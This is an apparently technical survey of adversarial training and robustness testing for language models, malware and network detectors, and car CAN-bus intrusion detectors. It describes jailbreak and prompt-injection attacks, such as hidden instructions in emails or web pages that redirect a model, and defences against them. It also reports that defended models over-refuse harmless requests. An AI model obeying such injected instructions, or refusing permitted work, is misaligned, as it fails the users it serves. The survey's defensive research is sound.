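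One update with Xhonneux and colleagues' method took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. They report that a whole run of R2D2 needs 299 times as much computation as a run of one version of their method. That figure assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, although Mazeika and colleagues reported 500.

Users can't type perturbed embeddings, so the method is useful only if the robustness carries over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it often did. On Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the same data without attacks gave no robustness, so the robustness came from the perturbations. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with only four models, so the result is weaker evidence than the 0.99 suggests.

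Fu and Wang (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and proved an upper bound on the error under attacks on the input itself. The bound falls as the training radius in embedding space grows. Real language models are far more complicated, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

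Comparisons between these defences are noisy. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40 per cent of requests against R2D2 and 10 per cent against CAT, whereas *MixAT* reports 7.5 per cent against R2D2 and 42.5 per cent against CAT. Both studies used 40 requests. When the *MixAT* researchers ran PAIR three times on the same CAT model, it succeeded on 42.5, 17.5 and 5.0 per cent of requests.

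### Attacks on internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that the internal layers represent ideas more abstractly than the embeddings do, so training there might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They perturb the activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, at four layers, each with its own L2 budget. They change activations only at the prompt's positions, using PGD to find the changes that make a harmful response most likely. They then train the model one step towards refusal with those changes in place.

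After refusal training without attacks, PAIR succeeded against Llama 3 8B 14.3 per cent of the time and GCG 3.9 per cent. Adding embedding and latent attacks reduced these rates to 3.3 and 0.9 per cent. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.9 to 61.3 per cent. On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so counting passes greatly overstates the time saved.

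Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal. The Llama 3 model answered 99.8 per cent of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. However, *MixAT* reports that the latent-trained Llama 3 model released online answered only 63.6 per cent on XSTest. The measured loss of helpfulness from a defence therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests the evaluator chooses.

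### What ε means for a language model

For an image, ε = 8/255 means the same thing for any model, but the meaning of an ε for embeddings or activations depends on how large those values are in a particular network. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set ε relative to the average size of a model's embeddings, at 0.1 for Gemma, 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.05 for Mistral. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) likewise uses 5, 7.5 and 10 per cent of the average embedding length for GPT-2.

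These budgets are too small to turn one word into an unrelated one. If two tokens have embeddings of average length at right angles to each other, the distance between them is √2 times that length, or about 14 to 28 times a budget of 5 to 10 per cent of the length. So a model can resist every perturbation within the budget and still fail when an attacker replaces a word.

Budgets for latent attacks are often absolute and vary widely. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 for three models, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 for its version of the method. Without the typical size of the activations at each layer, a reader cannot tell which attack is stronger. Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity and limit the attack only by its number of steps, so that they have one fewer setting to tune.

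Attacks that add text have a more natural budget, the number of tokens added. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theoretical and practical evidence from 2025 that training a model on short added strings protects it against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the length used in training.

### Combining text and embedding attacks

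The newer methods combine these approaches. In half of its training batches, MixAT starts from harmful requests that a language model has rewritten with one of 40 persuasion strategies. In the other half, it starts from the plain requests. It then runs an embedding attack around the starting text in both cases. The rewriting moves the prompt far from the original, and the embedding attack covers the region around the rewritten prompt.

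The next table gives results from *MixAT* as percentages. The third column is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one tested attack succeeded, and the last column is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | No defence | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
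| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | No defence | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent, released model | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No defence | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No defence | 100.0 | 98.8 |
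| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5 | 47.2 |

MixAT is far more robust than the earlier methods, and *MixAT* estimates that training Zephyr this way costs $11, compared with $192 for R2D2. But three of the four MixAT models refuse more than half of the harmless requests. Zephyr, the exception, answers 74 per cent of them, though this may be partly luck, because three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored 88.4, 74.0 and 62.8 per cent. When Zephyr was trained on the rewritten requests without embedding attacks, it answered 94.0 per cent of harmless requests, but at least one attack still succeeded on 77.5 per cent of harmful requests.

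*MixAT* also compares fresh attacks fairly directly with a fixed adversarial set, computed entirely on the original model before training. Replacing fresh attacks with the fixed set raised the share of requests on which some attack succeeded from 12.5 to 25 per cent on Zephyr and from 25 to 52.5 per cent on Llama 3. The test used 40 requests, so the Zephyr difference is only five requests. The Llama 3 difference is eleven, which is harder to attribute to chance.

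### Wider coverage and stronger attackers

Hu and colleagues argue that fresh attacks leave another gap, because they all start from the same limited set of requests. A model that resists an optimised attack may still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a second language model to write 1,000 prompts that could plausibly lead to each harmful response. For each response, it keeps the 16 prompts that work best on the target model, 1,600 in all. The text of these prompts then stays fixed, and the program computes new embedding attacks around it during training. Hu and colleagues report considerably better robustness than earlier methods.

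*CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which finds its own prompts instead of filling in templates. The defended model resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained on fixed templates, but it answered only 24 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests containing figurative language. It also refused most harmless requests about games, stories and the privacy of fictional characters. *CHASE* defends these refusals on the grounds that most real jailbreaks use role-play, but they are still a serious loss for a user who wants help with a novel.

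The strongest evidence that fresh text attacks can leave helpfulness intact comes from a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates new attacks against the current model for each batch. In each round, a second model proposes eight hidden instructions per training example, the model in training responds, and a judge scores how far each instruction succeeded. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts per example, the model trains on the most successful attempt. Running many of these requests in parallel kept the whole run on Llama 3.1 8B to 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

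Chen and colleagues then saved the attacks and used them as a fixed adversarial set for a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. The table gives success rates (%) for three attacks that they did not use in training. The earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains on simple fixed injections.

| Attack | Llama, earlier defence | Llama, fresh attacks | Qwen, earlier defence | Qwen, saved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
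| Genetic search | 89.1 | 12.3 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Tree search (TAP) | 84.6 | 12.2 | 90.1 | 12.5 |
| Trained attacker (PISmith) | 95.1 | 7.0 | 94.0 | 1.8 |

Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed from those of the undefended models, rising from 46.9 to 47.5 per cent for Llama and from 88.9 to 89.1 per cent for Qwen. One likely reason is that the model can respond correctly to a prompt injection without refusing. It should do what it would have done without the hidden instructions, much as a classifier should give an altered image the same label as the original.

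Chen and colleagues changed the loss as well as the training attacks. They credit the stronger training attacks with reducing attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss with reducing them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

The saved attacks worked much better than the *MixAT* comparison might suggest, possibly because the program found them while the Llama model was becoming more robust. The fixed attacks in *MixAT* all came from an undefended model. Chen and colleagues did not train Qwen on fresh attacks, so nobody knows how much more robust those would have made it. They also tried perturbing embeddings, which was faster, but they did not find it effective against prompt injection.

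### Budgets during training

None of these methods raises ε during training. Xhonneux and colleagues compared values between 0.00125 and 0.3 on Gemma, but each model kept one value throughout. Larger budgets made the models more robust and less useful. The GPT-2 study also used a separate run for each budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose their budget by trying several. R2D2 has no ε. Its prompts gain search steps as they stay in the pool, which lengthens the search but doesn't allow larger changes.

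The closest thing to a rising schedule is in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), which first trains a model in the ordinary way and then continues with embedding attacks at a constant ε. The paper reports that this order made a compute-heavy extra loss term largely unnecessary, but this does not show whether raising ε gradually would help. There seems to be no published comparison of a rising ε with a constant one in a language model, so the effect of a rising ε on jailbreaks, helpfulness and over-refusal is unknown.

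## Testing resistance to evasion

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, so an evaluator has to attack the finished, defended model as hard as a real attacker could before concluding that the defence works.

### Attacks on the old model

Testing a defended model with attacks computed on the undefended model can overstate the benefit of training. Suppose the undefended model labels 100 test inputs correctly and an attack changes 90 of those labels. The developer stores the altered inputs and trains a defended model that also labels all 100 originals correctly. Only 10 of the stored inputs fool the defended model, but the same attack run directly on that model succeeds on 70 inputs. Training therefore lowered the attack success rate by 20 percentage points, rather than the 80 suggested by the stored inputs.

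Any retraining would have produced some of the apparent gain. If the developer had retrained the undefended model from a different random start, the stored inputs might have fooled the new copy only 40 times, even though it would be no more robust than the original. Such a copy is a useful control when the attacks can't be recomputed. Stored attacks measure resistance to an attacker who has only the old model, but an evaluator should report them as transferred attacks.

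### Models that detect different numbers of inputs

Attack success rates leave out the inputs that a model gets wrong without an attack, so they can favour a bad model. Take two detectors and the same 100 malicious packets:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 95 | 40 |
| Hidden by the attack | 38 | 8 |
| Still detected | 57 | 32 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 20% |

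Detector B has half the attack success rate of detector A, yet it catches far fewer packets with or without an attack. The fairer comparison is how many of all 100 packets each detector still catches under attack. The two detectors must also have the same false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything would catch all 100 packets under any attack.

### Steps, restarts and budgets

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a fairly typical PGD test. Each attack takes 20 steps of 0.25ε, so it could travel 5ε, more than enough to cross the permitted range of 2ε. The attack runs from three random starting points, and an input counts as robust only if the model labels it correctly all three times. An evaluator can check whether 20 steps are enough by running many more on a sample of inputs. If accuracy falls noticeably, the original attack was too weak.

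Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, and tested them at two perturbation budgets. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Attack at ε = 0.1 | Attack at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The two adversarially trained networks are within 2.3 points of each other at a perturbation budget of 0.1 but 60 points apart at 0.2, so a test at 0.1 alone would have missed most of the difference. Testing above the training ε shows how suddenly the protection ends, and testing below it can reveal a model that resists only perturbations of the size it trained on. An evaluator can also use results at several budgets to calculate expected robustness.

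Durgule also recorded the loss at every attack step and found nearly the same curve for both adversarially trained networks, with final losses 0.052 apart. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones. However, the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally accurate, so this experiment only weakly supports the conclusion.

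### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which can arise unintentionally, hides a model's errors from gradient-based attacks without removing them. Obfuscated gradients had this effect in some models trained on fixed adversarial sets.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 0.87 for the correct class, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change their order for any input, so the same alterations still fool the classifier. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of e⁻²⁰⁰ or less, which round to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and robust accuracy under PGD rises although the model has not improved.

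Some results should make an evaluator suspect gradient masking, because they could not occur if the gradient attack were finding the worst alteration within the budget:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack with the same budget.
- Attacks transferred from another model, or attacks that use no gradients, succeed more often than the white-box attack.
- Accuracy rises as the budget grows, as it did in Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM-trained network between 3/255 and 5/255.
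- Accuracy stays above chance at a budget large enough to turn every image grey.

A model can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients from the attack in use. The evaluator should therefore also change the attack's loss.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make such checks routine. It needs no tuning for each model, and its standard version runs four attacks:

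- APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, with the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD, which pushes the input towards one wrong class at a time and repeats this for several classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not stop it.

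An image counts as robust only if the model survives all four. The targeted attack uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). "Logits" are the scores before softmax. In its simpler, untargeted form, the loss is

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so masking by scaling up the scores does not work against it.

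The choice of loss also matters on real models. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked adversarially trained networks with 100 steps at 8/255. Their own attack starts with cross-entropy, takes a few stabilising steps, and then switches to DLR. The table gives robust accuracy (%) for one network design and the time for the CIFAR-10 test.

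| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28 | 44.06 | 37.43 | 272 |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 32.52 | 276 |
| Al-Najjar and Jelasity's hybrid | 67.44 | 38.94 | 31.40 | 275 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29 | 38.81 | 31.28 | 1,938 |

Cross-entropy alone overstates robustness by three points on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny ImageNet. Both gaps are larger than most gains researchers report for budget schedules. The hybrid comes within 0.2 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time, so it would be a sensible choice for frequent checks during development.

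### Perturbations that match no real object

AutoAttack changes pixels independently, and any combination of pixel values is an image. In security data, features can depend on each other, so changing them independently can produce an impossible input. For example, a traffic detector might receive the number of connections, the total bytes and the bytes per connection as three features. Ten connections carrying 1,000 bytes in total average 100 bytes each. PGD might change the three values to 9, 1,020 and 104, but nine connections of 104 bytes carry 936 bytes, not 1,020, so no traffic could produce that input.

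A feature-space attack changes the numbers that the model receives, while a problem-space attack changes the object itself, such as a packet or a program, and the detector then computes the features as usual. Constrained feature-space attacks fall between the two because they change the numbers but follow known rules about how the features relate.

Problem-space attacks are harder because the mapping from objects to features rarely has an inverse, so an attacker who knows which feature values would evade the detector may not be able to build a packet that has them. Padding a packet to raise one feature also changes others, such as the total bytes and the average packet size, which may make the packet easier to detect. *REPLICANT* (2026), following earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues, lists four conditions for a valid problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes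 in practice, the malicious behaviour must survive, the result must look plausible to a human inspector, and the changes must survive the detector's preprocessing.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

Realistic attacks can be too slow for most developers to generate afresh during training. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured 0.002 seconds for a PGD attack on malware features and 45.3 seconds for AIMED, which modifies a Windows program and runs it in an isolated machine to check that it still works. They therefore tested whether training on fast, unrealistic attacks protects against slow, realistic ones.

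The experiments covered three tasks. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which obeys the constraints between traffic features. For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic attack swapped single characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the realistic attack on one dataset per task.

| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
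|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

None of the PGD examples for botnet traffic obeyed the constraints, yet training on them worked perfectly on all three botnet datasets. In the malware test, training on PGD examples was almost useless, and raising their number from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help.

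Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the two kinds of attack are. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes the attacks make, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. It averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic but only 0.39 for malware. AIMED also changed programs' features far more than PGD did.

The explanation is plausible, but the detectors and their training also differed. The botnet detector was a neural network that trained on fresh attacks. The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees without usable gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a separate neural network and retrained the forest on a fixed adversarial set. The result may be weak partly because the attacks were designed to fool that network rather than the forest.

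The perfect botnet scores cover only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100 per cent. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured performance on ordinary data with ROC AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random botnet example above a random normal one. ROC AUC hardly changed after PGD training, but false alarms could still have risen, because ROC AUC does not depend on the detector's alarm threshold.

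### Adversarial training for malware classifiers

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained on realistic attacks in spite of the cost. Their classifier, MalConv, reads the raw bytes of a program. They used three attacks that leave the program's behaviour intact:

- Replacement substitutes equivalent instructions for the original ones.
- Displacement moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
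- The Kreuk attack appends bytes to the end of the file.

A replacement attack originally took 4,424 seconds per program, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues sped up the code, limited the training attacks to ten rounds and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. Each process fetched the latest model parameters before it began an attack, so the attacks were nearly up to date with the model. Training fine-tuned an already trained classifier, and half of every batch was clean.

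They then recomputed the attacks on each trained model, with up to 200 rounds and five repeats on 100 malicious programs. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Original model | Best model trained on that attack | Model trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90 | 5 | 14 |
| Replacement | 26 | 6 | 13 |
| Kreuk | 84 | 30 | 21 |

The original model detected 96.1 per cent of malware at a threshold that falsely flags one harmless program in a thousand. The model trained on all three attacks detected 91.2 per cent. This drop matters for a detector that people rely on, but it is much smaller than the gain under attack.

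Training on attacks guided by the model's gradients lowered the success rate of displacement attacks from 90 to 13 per cent. Training on random changes of the same type lowered it only to 78 per cent.

The models gained most of their robustness early in training, but their detection rate took longer to recover. Models trained on displacement had an average detection rate of 89.8 per cent after 10,000 batches and 94.8 per cent after 55,000. A developer who stopped at 10,000 might have blamed adversarial training for a drop in detection that further training mostly reversed.

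The perturbation budget in these experiments is the permitted growth in file size. Training with 1 per cent growth protected against 5 per cent growth nearly as well as training with 5 per cent did. The result was very different for Durgule's image networks. Adding larger budgets to the Kreuk training cut detection from 96 to 17 per cent and increased the attack success rate. To keep false alarms at one in a thousand, the threshold had to be raised so far that malware could easily score below it. Lucas and colleagues counted every attacked program that ended below the threshold as a success, so some of those successes may be programs that the model would have missed anyway.

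### Later findings on malware

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that training files do not have to run. Its method overwrites influential bytes without checking whether the program still works. An earlier version had given modest robustness and cut detection to 86 per cent. The new version imitates the real attacks more closely, and it produced detectors that were on average 54 per cent more robust and 7 per cent more accurate on unaltered files than those from adversarial training, with 91 per cent less computation. This fits quite well with Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation that unrealistic examples can work if they resemble the real attack in the ways that affect the model.

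It remains hard to judge in advance whether the attacks used in training resemble the real ones. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that adapt as malware changes over time and that read each program as an image. PGD training did not consistently help against MalGuise, an attack that modifies the program itself, and MalGuise training gave no protection against PGD. A training budget of ε = 8/255 was not reliably better against MalGuise than 2/255. Raising ε trains the model on larger PGD alterations, which helps little if the real attack makes a different kind of change.

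### Are attacks on network detectors practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that most published attacks on traffic detectors assume far too much access. An outsider cannot edit the feature vector inside the detector, and must therefore change packets. To choose useful changes, the attacker needs to know which features the detector computes. Trial and error is difficult because the alarms go to the network's administrators, not to the sender. Some features, such as the size of the replies, depend on the target's behaviour and are outside the attacker's control. A change to a packet may also break the connection or disarm the attack it carries.

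They do find three routes that might work, each with a drawback:

- The attacker can add random padding without any knowledge of the detector, but this may make the traffic easier to detect.
- The attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from response times or processor load, which are noisy signals and take time to collect.
- The attacker can train a substitute model on captured traffic. In the example they examine, the attacker has half of the target's training data.

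Their conclusion is milder than their title. They say that attacks can harm these detectors, but that research has concentrated on unrealistic attacks and may encourage needlessly expensive defences. Their argument also depends on the setting, since someone who sends a file controls all of its bytes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that Gmail's malware classifier relies partly on a neural network that transferred attacks can fool by changing only a few bytes.

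### Retraining after deployment

elShehaby and Matrawy add that a detector may have changed by the time an attack is ready. They retrained three detectors daily on a mixture of new and old traffic, without adversarial examples, and attacked them using gradients from the first day. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD.

| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | Gradients one day old | Gradients two days old |
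|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| Convolutional network | 99.7 | 58.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8 | 15.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The experiment measures how well an old attack transfers to a newer model. It doesn't measure the newer model's robustness, because elShehaby and Matrawy never recomputed the attacks on it. An attacker with the current model's gradients might do as much damage on the third day as on the first. The design is meant to represent an attacker who is always a day or two late, and the results against that attacker are encouraging.

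The experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy did not include a copy retrained on the first day's data from a new random start, so it is unclear whether the new traffic mattered or whether any second training run would have done the same. The support vector machine's complete recovery is also surprising, because a linear model trained on overlapping data should usually keep much of its old weakness. They acknowledge that updates can introduce new errors on inputs the model previously handled correctly, and they expect retraining to do little against random padding, which doesn't use gradients.

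In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (September 2026), Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues studied detectors that update after every record instead of once a day. For adversarial training, the program first trained the model on each clean record, then attacked the updated model with an altered copy of the record and trained it on that copy too.

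In the test, the attacker could query the finished model and see its predictions. The accuracy of an undefended detector called Leveraging Bagging, which combines many decision trees, fell from 99.6 to 83.4 per cent. The adversarially trained version fell only from 99.3 to 98.5 per cent. Constant updating does not by itself protect a detector from someone who can query the current version, though elShehaby and Matrawy would reply that outsiders seldom have that access.

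The attack was also weak. It tried moving one feature at a time by a fifth of its range and kept a change only if it altered the label by itself, so it could not combine small changes. Nwokoye and colleagues point out that this is why a budget ten times larger did no extra damage. They did not check that the altered records matched possible traffic. They also froze the models for the test and reused records from training, so the 98.5 per cent is little evidence of how the models would perform on new traffic or under attack while still learning.

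On the live stream, where each detector classified a record before learning from it, the adversarially trained version of Leveraging Bagging had lower and less stable accuracy than the undefended one. The 99.3 per cent accuracy on clean records does not reflect this loss because it was measured after training on those same records.

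## The method applied to intrusion detectors in cars

The controller area network, or CAN bus, carries messages between a car's electronic units. Each message has an identifier, a length code and up to eight bytes of data, and every unit receives it. When two units start sending at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes first, so an attacker who floods the bus with low-identifier messages can block the other units from sending.

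An intrusion detector has to classify messages by their identifiers, contents and timing. Marchiori and Conti introduced adaptive online adversarial training to make such detectors harder to evade.

### Three cars, three networks and four attacks

Marchiori and Conti used the Survival dataset, which contains traffic from a Hyundai Sonata, a Kia Soul and a Chevrolet Spark. It has legitimate messages and three kinds of attack: flooding attacks, "fuzzy" attacks with random identifiers, and "malfunction" attacks, which replace the data under particular identifiers with false values. The detector has to tell these four classes apart. They discarded surplus messages to make the classes equal in size, and trained on 80 per cent of those that remained.

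They trained three small networks for each car: a fully connected network with 64 hidden units, a convolutional network with one convolutional layer, and an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which is designed for sequences. All nine detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.993 on ordinary traffic.

They then attacked every detector with FGSM, BIM, PGD and RFGSM (a version of FGSM with a random step) at maximum budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They tested all nine detectors on each of the resulting 108 sets of altered messages. The table gives average F1 scores before any defence.

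| Attack | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.251 |
| BIM | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.356 |
| PGD | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.265 |
| RFGSM | 0.356 | 0.361 | 0.333 |

The attacks clearly disrupted the detectors, but black-box attacks did more damage than white-box attacks in every row. This is odd, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with none. Marchiori and Conti attribute the strength of the black-box attacks to messages from other cars, whose characteristics the detector has never seen. But a detector trained on the Sonata might also misclassify unaltered messages from the Soul, and they do not report that control. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be an effect of switching cars.

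FGSM also did more damage than BIM, which takes several steps and should be stronger. The attacks came from Torchattacks, a software library whose default for BIM is ten steps of 2/255, which can move a value by at most 0.078 in total. Marchiori and Conti do not give their step sizes, but if they kept the default, BIM could not have used all of even the smallest of their three budgets, while FGSM would have used all of each.

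### Two readings of the budget formula

In the new method, Marchiori and Conti set the size of the attacks with this formula:

εᵢ = ε_max × i / num_batches

They define i as the epoch but divide it by the number of batches. If i really is the epoch, ε rises slowly over the whole run. If i is the batch, ε rises to its maximum in every epoch and then starts again. Take a maximum of 0.3, the 30 epochs for which they trained their original detectors, and an assumed 500 batches per epoch:

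| Point in training | ε if i is the epoch | ε if i is the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1, batch 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Epoch 1, batch 250 | 0.0006 | 0.15 |
| Epoch 1, batch 500 | 0.0006 | 0.3 |
| Epoch 2, batch 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| Epoch 30, batch 500 | 0.018 | 0.3 |

If ε rises once per epoch, it ends at 0.018, or 6 per cent of its supposed maximum of 0.3, and would need 500 epochs to reach that maximum. The final ε would also depend on the batch size. Halving the batch size would give 1,000 batches per epoch, so ε would end at 0.009.

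The batch reading is more likely. Viti's Politecnico di Milano thesis, *Adapt or Get Schooled*, reimplements the method. It describes the original ε as growing within each epoch and keeps this as a central part of the design. However, this reading fits the stated motive less well. Marchiori and Conti wanted ε to reflect the model's increasing ability during training, but under this reading ε drops back to almost zero at the start of every epoch, when the model is no weaker than it was one batch earlier.

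### Fine-tuning compared with the new method

Marchiori and Conti compared their method with fine-tuning the finished detectors on adversarial samples. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three cars. The scores under attack are also averaged over the four attacks and three budgets, so they don't show how either defence depends on ε.

| Network | Training | Clean | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
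|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Fine-tuning | 0.376 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.679 |
| Fully connected | Adaptive online | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.796 | 0.671 |
| Convolutional | Fine-tuning | 0.559 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.692 |
| Convolutional | Adaptive online | 0.996 | 0.880 | 0.741 | 0.621 |
| LSTM | Fine-tuning | 0.367 | 0.963 | 0.804 | 0.661 |
| LSTM | Adaptive online | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.808 | 0.673 |

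The new method's advantage is entirely in clean performance. Its clean F1 stays within 0.01 of the original detectors', while a fine-tuned detector with a clean F1 of 0.376 would be useless in a car. Under attack, fine-tuning scores higher in seven of the nine comparisons, and both exceptions are for the LSTM.

Some of the fine-tuning scores are too high to measure robustness. An attacker can leave a message unaltered, so a detector's accuracy under the strongest permitted attack cannot exceed its clean accuracy. Yet all three fine-tuned networks score far higher under white-box attack than on clean traffic. The scores are F1 rather than accuracy, but the classes were equal in size, so this difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.376 and 0.956. The attacks must have made the messages easier for these detectors to classify, much as label leaking did in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet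 networks.

### Details that affect the comparison

Marchiori and Conti do not report whether they included any clean messages in fine-tuning. They describe it only as further training on "adversarial samples" or "an adversarial dataset", and the instructions for their code give no further detail. If they included none, one would expect the collapse in clean F1, and adding some might have fixed most of the problem without fresh attacks or a rising ε.

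It is also unclear whether Marchiori and Conti recomputed the attacks after training the defended detectors. In their instructions, the saved attack files come from the original detectors, and a later script trains detectors with both kinds of adversarial training and evaluates them. The instructions do not mention new attacks on the defended detectors. If the script tests them on the saved files, the "white-box" scores measure only resistance to attacks made against the original detectors.

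The training and test data may also overlap. Marchiori and Conti generated their 108 sets of altered messages from the test portion of the data, and these are the only stored attacks they describe. If they fine-tuned on these sets, they may have tested the detectors on the same altered messages used for training, which would help explain the white-box F1 of 0.997. They may instead have divided the sets into training and test parts, or generated others from the training data, but they confirm neither possibility in the paper or the code's instructions.

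Overlap would inflate fine-tuning's scores under attack, and a lack of clean messages would lower its score on ordinary traffic. The comparison therefore shows little about how well a careful developer could do with a fixed adversarial set.

### Errors in the original features

Viti found several mistakes in the original implementation. One is in how it handled identifiers, which are hexadecimal numbers and can contain the letters A to F. The program removed the letters instead of converting the number to decimal. The identifiers 1A0 and 1B0, which should become 416 and 432, both became 10, so the detector could not tell them apart.

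A more serious mistake was to generate attacks without rescaling the features that needed it. The Torchattacks library requires inputs between 0 and 1, as in a scaled image, and limits the altered values to the same range. The original detectors received the identifier, the length code, the time since the last message with the same identifier, and 64 separate data bits. Only the bits were sure to lie in that range, and an attack could turn a bit of 1 into 0.7, which no message can carry. Viti notes that this caused no error message but produced altered messages that break the rules of the protocol.

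For example, if a message with identifier 316 and eight bytes of data is attacked with ε = 0.3, the attack moves each value by at most 0.3. The limit then cuts the identifier from about 316 to 1 and the length from about 8 to 1. This changes the identifier by 315, over a thousand times the budget, regardless of the gradient.

This could explain several of the original results, although Viti does not pursue the point:

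- Attacks would transfer well between networks, because the same message would end up with the same identifier and length whichever network produced the attack.
- A detector fine-tuned only on altered messages would never see an identifier above 1, so ordinary traffic would look unfamiliar and its clean F1 would collapse.
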